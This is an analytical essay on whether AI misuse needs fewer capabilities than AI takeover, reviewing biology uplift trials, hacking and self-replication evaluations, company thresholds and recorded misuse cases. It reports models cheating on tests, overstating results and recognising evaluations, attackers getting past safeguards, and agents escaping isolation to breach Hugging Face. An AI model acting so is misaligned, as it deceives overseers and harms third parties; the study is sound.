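Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) mentions early-stage wet-lab trials, but the trial it describes in detail involved no lab work. Beginners wrote plans for a hypothetical biological project with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or the existing model Kimi K3. Those who used Beam scored lower, but the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. Because it compared one AI model with another, it also can't show how much either helps beyond what the internet already offers.

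### Bigger gains on paper

Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, using AI for some and not for others. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked on longer computing problems either with or without AI.

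The paper describes participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, so it slightly exaggerates the difference in accuracy. The share of correct answers was about 5 percent without AI and a little over 17 percent with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The effect is still large and statistically clear, although people with AI got more than four in five answers wrong.

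Experts had answered four of the sets without AI, and beginners with AI outscored them on three. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, beginners scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, while the experts scored 22 percent. The experts might have done better with more than the 15 to 30 minutes they had for each question.

AI made no clear difference on one problem. The organisers had given both groups the published scientific paper containing the key information, and the average scores were 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore had to read a paper rather than search for the right one. If they are right, much of AI's value to a beginner lies in finding and selecting information, and AI helps less once the beginner has the right document. They also note that the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions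 and that some models refused to answer, so the result may have other causes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar result, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It asked people without expertise to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Instructions counted as feasible if they scored high enough on a ten-point scale. The practical effect depends on how many people would have succeeded with only the internet. If 5 percent would have, 4.7 times the odds raises the figure to about 20 percent, and if 20 percent would have, to about 54 percent. The institute tested only some of the instructions in a laboratory, to confirm that the scale was sound.

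AI also helps people with far more training write plans. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview described a trial with PhD biologists. Participants with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a virology planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan was fully workable. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, gives the average number of critical failures per plan as 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. If those figures are right, newer models don't always give better help, at least in trials of this size.

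### From the page to the bench

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues did. Both trials took place in 2025 and used many of the same models, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks, the participants, or how the researchers measured success.

Part of the explanation is that a laboratory task requires more than a good plan. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a sound plan from 20 percent to 60 percent, and one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. The share who succeed in the laboratory then also triples, from 2 percent to 6 percent. In a trial with 77 people in each group, this would mean about two successes without AI and five with it, and a trial of that size would usually fail to detect the effect.

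This can't be the whole explanation. The ratio would still be three, but the best estimate from the Active Site trial was 1.42, with an upper limit of 2.62. Something must also make AI less helpful in the lab than on paper.

One likely reason is that researchers give partial credit. A plan that gets nine things right and makes one critical error scores well but doesn't work in a laboratory. The biologists in Anthropic's trial earned almost two-thirds of the available marks with plans that contained several critical failures. AI can therefore raise average scores a lot without making many more plans succeed.

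Beginners with only the internet also manage better at the bench than in written tests. Plenty of videos demonstrate cell handling, and more than half of the internet group in the Active Site trial learned to keep cells alive without AI. People could rarely answer the written questions by searching, which left AI much more room to help. People at the bench can also learn from their failed attempts over several weeks, with or without an adviser.

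Written tests also leave out some of the work a beginner must do in the laboratory, because an expert has already noticed the problem, decided what matters and described it in the correct terms. A beginner may not realise that anything is wrong, or may not know which details to report. Hong and colleagues think this explains part of the gap. They found that 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined a photograph of an experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, similarly warns that existing tests may miss the failed experiments and unclear images of ordinary laboratory work.

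It is unclear whether beginners would do better if they used AI more. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more heavily were not clearly more likely to keep their cells alive. But in the UK AI Security Institute's own laboratory studies, beginners who interacted more with the model succeeded more often. The institute says that beginners with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no figures and doesn't say how many would have succeeded without AI. In both cases, keen participants may have used the model more and also worked harder, so the results don't show whether using it more affects success.

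Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while beginners with AI averaged 0.25. This is evidence for one of the exceptions to the proof that misuse becomes possible no later than takeover. If beginners get only half of the model's knowledge because they ask poor questions or reject good answers, misuse needs a more knowledgeable AI than a takeover would.

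On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, however, beginners with AI scored higher than the best model alone (0.28 versus 0.21). An AI without robots also has to rely on people for physical work. If it recruited untrained people for laboratory work, it would face the same difficulty in coaching them as an AI adviser does.

### How hard the missing skills are to learn

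If AI can't teach manual skill, misuse depends on how quickly beginners can learn it on their own. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical work suggests that even well-funded programmes failed because they lacked tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio argue that the term “tacit knowledge” covers too many different things. SecureBio also did much of the reanalysis of the Active Site trial.

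They arrange laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. Carrying out a whole procedure in the right order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the literature on tacit knowledge is often about the expert judgment that takes longest to learn, while the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

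One argument that ordinary people can learn laboratory biology is that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that the skills are common, but most of those students had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to copy, which someone who has to work in secret does not have.

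The Active Site trial is better evidence on this point because nobody taught the participants, and its results partly support each side. More than half of the internet group kept human cells alive through several generations, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But about a fifth of all participants never met the standard for measuring liquids, one of the simplest skills on SecureBio's list. So many struggled at first that on the second day the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on to the other tasks. Some of those who never met the standard had dropped out, so these figures somewhat understate what people can learn in eight weeks.

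The low completion rate for the core tasks is also weaker evidence of a skill barrier than it seems. Suppose a beginner has an independent 50 percent chance of learning each of three skills in the time available. Only 12.5 percent of beginners would learn all three, even though no single skill is especially hard. More time might raise a plotter's chance of learning each skill to 80 percent, and so the chance of learning all three to 51 percent, which means this kind of barrier delays people more than it stops them.

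How long tacit knowledge remains a barrier depends on which part of it matters most. AI can't supply manual skill, but people can develop it with practice. Judgment takes people much longer to develop, but an AI adviser could supply it if the model is good enough and the user can show it what is happening. Neither looks like a permanent obstacle for a patient person working alone with a very good adviser.

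SecureBio's title overstates this evidence. The barrier isn't a myth, because lack of experience clearly stops many beginners for at least eight weeks. The evidence is much stronger for the warning against treating that barrier as a security strategy. Some beginners in the trial passed each test without a teacher, and a malicious group could recruit several people and keep the best.

### People with more experience

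Almost all of this evidence concerns beginners, who may not be the people AI makes most dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. These users also start closer to success. Sandberg and Nelson model an attack as a chain of steps and find that stronger actors account for most of the danger when the chain is long, so improving their chances slightly could matter more than improving a beginner's chances a lot.

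Trained people could instead gain less from AI on routine work, because they already know much of what it would tell them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on keeping cells alive, but everyone in the trial was a novice, so the participants differed only slightly in experience.

No published wet-lab trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists. Anthropic's trial with PhD biologists was done on paper, not in a lab. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a harmless laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments. This shows that a model can contribute useful ideas to people who know how to carry them out, but the project didn't compare scientists who had AI with scientists who didn't.

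Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, explains why trials with experts are difficult in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experts are harder to recruit than students. Testing whether AI helps experts invent something also requires a way to judge success at a task nobody has done before, and stricter oversight because the results could be dangerous. Righetti argues that researchers should begin piloting such trials now.

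Even trials with beginners are slow. This one cost $1.9 million and needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. Companies released four new leading AI models while it was running, and the models it tested were no longer the best available when the results appeared in February 2026. Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months, and says that an uplift of 15 percentage points, for example, would be easier to interpret now that a baseline exists. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. That trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan.

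Developers have to decide how to protect their models before such trials are done. According to a September 2026 review by MCNAIR, Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. The company made that judgment without a large wet-lab trial of those models. MCNAIR urges it to expand its tests with human participants, particularly on whether its models could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

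Even a trial that found a large effect would not show how much the danger had grown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. They evidently expect much of the risk to depend on things a laboratory trial doesn't measure, such as how many people would try.

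## Tests of models and the order in which dangerous capabilities appear

Testing a model without a human user is much cheaper than a laboratory trial, so evaluators can give the same test to each new model and see when one first passes. If misuse requires fewer AI capabilities than an autonomous takeover, models should pass tests of the knowledge an attacker wants before they pass tests of acting alone, hiding and spreading.

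The dates when dangerous capabilities appeared are easiest to compare when one organisation ran all the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, and its December 2025 report covers both the capabilities that help people misuse AI and those an AI would need to take over autonomously.

| Ability | Mainly useful to | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
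| Answering open-ended biology questions | A human attacker | Early 2024 | Models first outscored biologists with PhDs |
| Working out why an experiment failed | A human attacker | Mid-2024 | Models first outscored experts |
| Writing laboratory instructions | A human attacker | Late 2024 | Models first wrote feasible ones |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | An AI acting alone | Mid-2025 | Over 40% success, up from under 5% in late 2023 |
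| Simplified steps of self-replication | An AI acting alone | Summer 2025 | Over 60% success, up from under 5% in early 2023 |

This is the order we would expect if the argument is right. The models' lead over experts in biology is also large. PhD holders scored 38 percent on the biology questions, while the best models of 2025 scored roughly 61 percent. On questions about failed experiments, experts scored 44 percent and the best models roughly 83 percent. By mid-2025, models had also overtaken experts at giving advice based on photographs of an experiment.

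The self-replication figure is less alarming than it looks. It covers 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, and the models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computers. They did worse at installing themselves on those computers and staying there. Black and colleagues designed RepliBench to test these steps separately, so failing a step is stronger evidence about whether a model can self-replicate than passing one. An AI that can't rent a computer probably can't spread by renting computers, but an AI that can do each step in a test may still fail to do them all in a row unnoticed.

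AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer overall figure for self-replication, but models' software ability has kept rising quickly. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for the best model of 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, a 180-fold increase.

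An attacker also has to get past the model's safeguards. AISI managed this with every system it had tested by late 2025, but the effort varied. For two models released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. An attacker who can't do this can wait for an open-weight model. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The dates in the table therefore show when an ability first existed, and many attackers would get it later.

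### Hacking

Hacking complicates the comparison, because a human attacker could use it and an AI attempting a takeover would probably need it.

AISI estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, explains that it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February. The length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling every 4.2 months,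 which suggests that the acceleration isn't limited to AISI's own tests.

The tests can no longer measure how capable the best models are, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI therefore relies more on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack through a long series of steps. In 2025, models could often complete the easiest early stage of one range but rarely the next two stages. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts.

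That network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no way in deliberately left by its designers. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months earlier, never did. AISI had disabled the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse.

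In these tests, a person supplied the aim and the target, and the model did the rest. A criminal who can't hack would now need to contribute very little, so the gap between the capabilities an AI needs for misuse and those it needs to act autonomously is much narrower in hacking than in biology.

Some of the difference remains, however. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that Astra scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or avoiding the defenders' detection tools, Astra scored 52 percent, barely above Sol's 51 percent. An AI that needs to keep its position for years would care a great deal about evasion, while a thief who wants to copy some files and leave may not care whether the victim notices the next day.

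### Doing AI research

An AI that could do AI research without people might improve itself and so acquire whatever other capabilities it lacked. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this ability in autumn 2026. It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

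Epoch chose two models that had not seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. Each had enough computing time to run one specialised chip for 3,000 hours, or about four months. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared the two methods after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method did not help.

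Both models overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used such a system would have to check all of the system's work, which would remove much of the benefit of automating it.

Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while it was preparing the results. Astra got the highest score of any model, but the paper was probably in both models' training data, and Astra built its method from a partial copy of the published one. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and stopped after several failed experiments. These better results are therefore weak evidence about whether the models can invent something. Neither model matched the original, which suggests that carrying out a known idea was still difficult.

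This test had a single human invention as its target, and a different one might have been easier. But a second test had a similar outcome. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies based on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both answers. Agents do much better when a computer can immediately check whether they have succeeded.

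The same models are already useful to human researchers. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to get as far as the others got in eight. Yet Fable 5 had discovered nothing when Epoch left it to work alone. The presence of a person may not explain the whole contrast, because METR's task was also easier and had a clear measure of success. The contrast is still consistent with the argument about misuse, though this research had nothing to do with weapons.

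### TakeOverBench

TakeOverBench is a website that collects scores on existing tests to track progress towards an AI takeover. Two campaigning organisations, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, launched it in January 2026. It starts from the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023. The table gives the scores that the site showed in about March 2026.

| Capability | Test that represents it | Best score | Months since the last record |
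|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Self-replication | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Hacking | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capabilities Test | 48% | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Long-range planning | METR's task lengths | 12% | 4 |

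These scores aren't on a common scale, so the higher score for self-replication doesn't show that models are closer to being dangerous in that area than in biological weapons. The 48 percent on the virology questions is more than twice the experts' average, but no such comparison is available for the 68 percent on a set of simplified replication tasks.

TakeOverBench also projects each score into the future. For a test with a maximum score, it fits an S-shaped curve that levels off near the maximum. For a measure without a maximum, it fits exponential growth. Each projection starts from the latest record. The curves have generally gone up, and they suggest roughly when models will approach a test's maximum score. They can't show when a takeover would become possible, because nobody has established which score on any of these tests would be enough.

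Some of the tests are also weak substitutes for the ability they represent. MakeMeSay is a game in which a model tries to get its conversation partner to say a secret word, which is quite different from persuading an army to change sides. ForecastBench measures how well a model predicts events, but a politician also has to bring them about. The site has no test for deception, which is one of the nine capabilities on the original list and one of those a rogue AI would need most. The site still covers nine capabilities because it counts chemical and biological weapons separately.

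The number of capabilities needed for a takeover depends on the route, as the site's four scenarios show. A takeover with weapons of mass destruction requires seven of the capabilities, and one by AI systems that already hold powerful positions requires three. A takeover by self-improvement requires only AI development, which is as few capabilities as misuse requires, but the AI has to be good enough at it to produce all the others. The models in Epoch's test were far from that level.

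### How good the evidence on loss of control is

Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that AI systems did not have the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Singapore convened a large international group in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research, and the group's published conclusions repeated this judgement. The group added that tests of replication or resistance to shutdown provide early evidence about separate components, but don't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Both publications came before the models that solved AISI's hardest range. Those models are much better at hacking, but the judgement was not based on hacking ability alone.

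*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is more cautious about what can be concluded. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that a dangerous system might have, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They classed a study as only "speculative" if it failed any of these criteria.

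They judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Most of the studies found signs of danger, but the rating was low because the experiments were artificial and no study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. Only two studies covered self-replication, and their results conflicted.

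Situational awareness was the only property for which the evidence leaned against there being a danger, although TakeOverBench reports a score of 85 percent for it. Uuk and colleagues explain that both can be true because a model may answer questions about itself correctly from memorised facts about AI models, without being able to use those facts to work out where it is and what is happening to it. A later AISI experiment came closer to testing that ability. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent confined to an isolated test computer had identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

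The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do. Its more lasting point is that good evidence about loss of control may never be available in advance, because researchers can't responsibly release an AI onto the internet to see whether it would spread. Uuk and colleagues warn regulators that loss of control may therefore always look less well established than dangers with a simpler chain of causes, even if it is just as serious. Biological misuse is also hard to test, but less so, because researchers can substitute a harmless virus and keep most of the work the same.

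Evidence about what models tend to do is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In simulations that AISI reported on the same month, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to tamper, without permission, with software that other people rely on. Both results may be right, since a model can learn to avoid one kind of unauthorized action and not another. Neither is much evidence of how a model would behave given a real opportunity to escape human control.

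### Thresholds that companies have declared

The leading AI companies have each published capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards, and their announcements are another record of the order in which dangers have appeared. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. It rates a model Critical in hacking if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind has an early-warning level below each of its thresholds.

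| Date | Company and model | Area | What the company declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biological and similar weapons | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biological and similar weapons | Early-warning level reached |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking | Treated as High, as a precaution |
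| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Not reached |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking | High, but not Critical |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Critical |
| By October 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | AI research | Not reached |

Dangerous capabilities appeared first in biology and then in hacking, and are still to come in AI research. This order fits the argument that misuse needs fewer capabilities than takeover, since help with biological weapons is useful mainly to people, while automated AI research matters more for a system that could act alone.

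The entries vary a great deal in how much they establish, though. In 2025 Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. The Active Site trial, which ran that summer, found no clear benefit to beginners on its main measure. The companies may well have been right to take precautions before the evidence was in, but in biology the date on which they became worried came before the date on which the danger became real.

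The declaration about Astra is stronger. Before the release, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level. At launch, it announced that Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity", as quoted by Goryachev. Yet Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Perhaps the two organisations mean different things by "hardened", or perhaps Astra qualified under the second half of OpenAI's definition. In either case, the Critical level describes what a model can do without human help. By September 2026, a company had declared that its model reached its highest threshold for a skill on most lists of takeover requirements, while there was still little evidence that AI helps beginners do laboratory work.

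The AI research entries also depend on how the companies wrote their thresholds. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's automated tests that the company could no longer use them to rule out the danger. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both AI research thresholds as not reached. Replacing a professional is a much higher standard than advising a beginner, so a model would probably reach the biology threshold first even if it were equally good at biology and AI research.

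### Whether the biology tests were just easier

Much the same is true of AISI's tests. The first biology tests that models passed required answers to questions, the next required written instructions, and the tests of autonomy required a long series of actions. In every field, including those with no connection to danger, models learned to answer questions before they learned to act. A written examination on how to rent computers and copy files onto them would presumably have been easy for a model in 2024, but nobody would have concluded from a pass that the model could replicate itself.

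When the biology tests also required a series of actions, the models' lead was much less clear. In 2025, AISI asked agents to design pieces of DNA on a computer. The agents could find the relevant information in online databases, but they struggled to complete a design. At about the same time, the best models were finishing hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time. The tasks may not have been equally hard, but the results give no sign that models were better at biology than at software when they had to do all the work.

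The measured gap between capabilities also depends on the choice of pass mark. Suppose one evaluator considers a model dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert an hour, and another sets the level at eight hours. Eight hours is three doublings of one hour, so the second evaluator would first judge a model dangerous 14 months after the first evaluator at AISI's faster rate, or two years after at the slower rate. In AISI's tests, models reached the pass mark in biology roughly a year and a half before they could complete hour-long software tasks. A different but equally reasonable pass mark could have removed most of that lead or doubled it.

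Evaluators also tend to underestimate how well a model can act alone, because long tasks use a lot of computing and evaluators usually limit it. AISI notes in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit changes both how capable agents appear and how fast they seem to improve. The limit affects results less when a model answers a question in one reply.

Cheating can inflate a model's test results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated such cases. Results can also mislead if a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Apollo Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the results could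 not provide reliable evidence about whether it was aligned.

The order in which dangerous capabilities appear in tests is still somewhat informative, since the tests for misuse and takeover differ partly because the two routes differ. If an attacker needs only advice, a biology exam comes closer to testing what misuse requires than a computing exam would to testing what a takeover requires. But neither the model-only tests nor the laboratory trials have shown that advice is enough.

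Developers could also choose to change the order. In October 2026 AISI examined whether removing some of the training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight protein models. The method worked and did little damage to other abilities, but further training might restore the missing knowledge. If developers could make the removal last, future models could become better at acting alone without becoming better at advising someone who wants a biological weapon.

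## Recorded cases and how the work was divided between people and AI

In September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and AI agents did most of the technical work.

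The hackers wrote a program that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to Claude agents, which explored networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. The hackers disguised the purpose of the work so that Claude would cooperate. A person had to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of what to copy.

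Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. At times there were several requests a second, too many for anyone to direct individually. The company doesn't publish the calculation, but it gives two examples that allow a rough check. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time was therefore between about 1 and 14 percent.

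The human share would be tiny if we counted individual actions, and larger if we counted the effort of writing the program, choosing targets and checking results. Anthropic could also see only the work that passed through Claude. The estimate is good evidence that people didn't direct every step, but weak evidence of how many skilled hackers the group could have done without.

The group needed people to check the results because Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented things, such as passwords that didn't work. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic considered Claude's unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

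A state-backed hacking group used mostly standard tools and had little need for an expert adviser. AI gave it extra labour, which let it attack many organisations at once. This kind of misuse requires an agent that can use tools and keep working for days, whereas the argument that misuse needs few capabilities depends on the person doing most of that work. But the hackers could presumably have done the same things by hand, only more slowly. Real cases show how much work people chose to hand over to AI, which may be far more than they had to.

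### The work people kept

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, criminals and lone individuals now work in much the same way. In one theft, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login data from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Across the hacking cases, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

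The case of a group in northern Yemen is closer to the original argument, in which AI supplies one missing part. The group was developing a guided rocket and other missiles, and it had the hardware and some relevant expertise. It used Claude in place of software engineers to write the guidance software, with one instance writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

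The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

People were also necessary in a much less violent case. A Chinese app studio ran a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The personas couldn't make live video calls, so the studio hired people to make the calls and convince users that the apps were authentic. An AI acting alone would have had to recruit and pay those workers itself.

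### Scientists and risky biology

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. The table leaves out the details of the research, some of which Anthropic also withheld.

| Subject | What the scientists had | What they sought | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Virologists and a planned site at a military research institute | A grant application for work on making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, but Claude later edited other documents from the research |
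| Avian influenza | A credible institution and probably samples of the virus | Help with planning, data analysis and writing | Gave mostly clerical help, using older and weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A state-linked laboratory with high-containment facilities | A grant application on how the viruses evade immunity | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
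| Animal venoms | A state-supported research programme | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones | Helped with both |
| Toxins | A national research programme | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | Helped with both, and kept parts of the reports vague on request |

These people had scientific training and institutional support, and some probably had access to dangerous viruses, unlike the isolated beginner in Amodei's and Karnofsky's arguments. They wanted to save time on planning, analysis and paperwork. Anthropic thinks Claude's help in such cases ranges from organising documents to speeding up the research itself, but there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how much longer the scientists would have taken without Claude.

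People outside the projects also don't know what the scientists intended. Anthropic says it is not claiming that they meant harm. Each project could have had a peaceful purpose, such as developing vaccines or painkillers. The orthopoxvirus application proposed removing a gene to make the virus weaker, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

The scientists' secrecy is ambiguous too. In all five cases they got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, but any scientist in those countries would have had to do that to use Claude, even for harmless work. The request for vague progress reports and the plan to work at a military institute are more suspicious. Still, armies also pay for defensive research, and scientists have other reasons to keep results confidential.

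Even scientists who answer honestly might not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors hadn't told them the programme's purpose.

These five cases are therefore not established examples of misuse. Anthropic concludes that they are evidence of state-linked researchers evading its controls to do work with both peaceful and harmful uses, "not of the imminence of biological threats".

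The chikungunya case also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. The scientists reached Claude through an intermediary that served dozens of researchers. Anthropic banned the intermediary's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator then built a system that sent biology questions to other companies' models, which were less likely to refuse.

### The agents that cheated on a test

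In the most serious recorded case that no person intended, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the usual safeguards and tried to cut the agents off from the internet.

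No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a hard task, the more likely they were to look for a way around it. Agents in separate test runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store that OpenAI had let them use. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

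On July 8, agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software store. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, found passwords that its users had accidentally exposed, and used them to get into its systems. Less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on one of the company's servers, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

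Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company at first knew only that an autonomous agent was responsible, not which model powered it. A victim in that position can't tell whether a person directed the attack.

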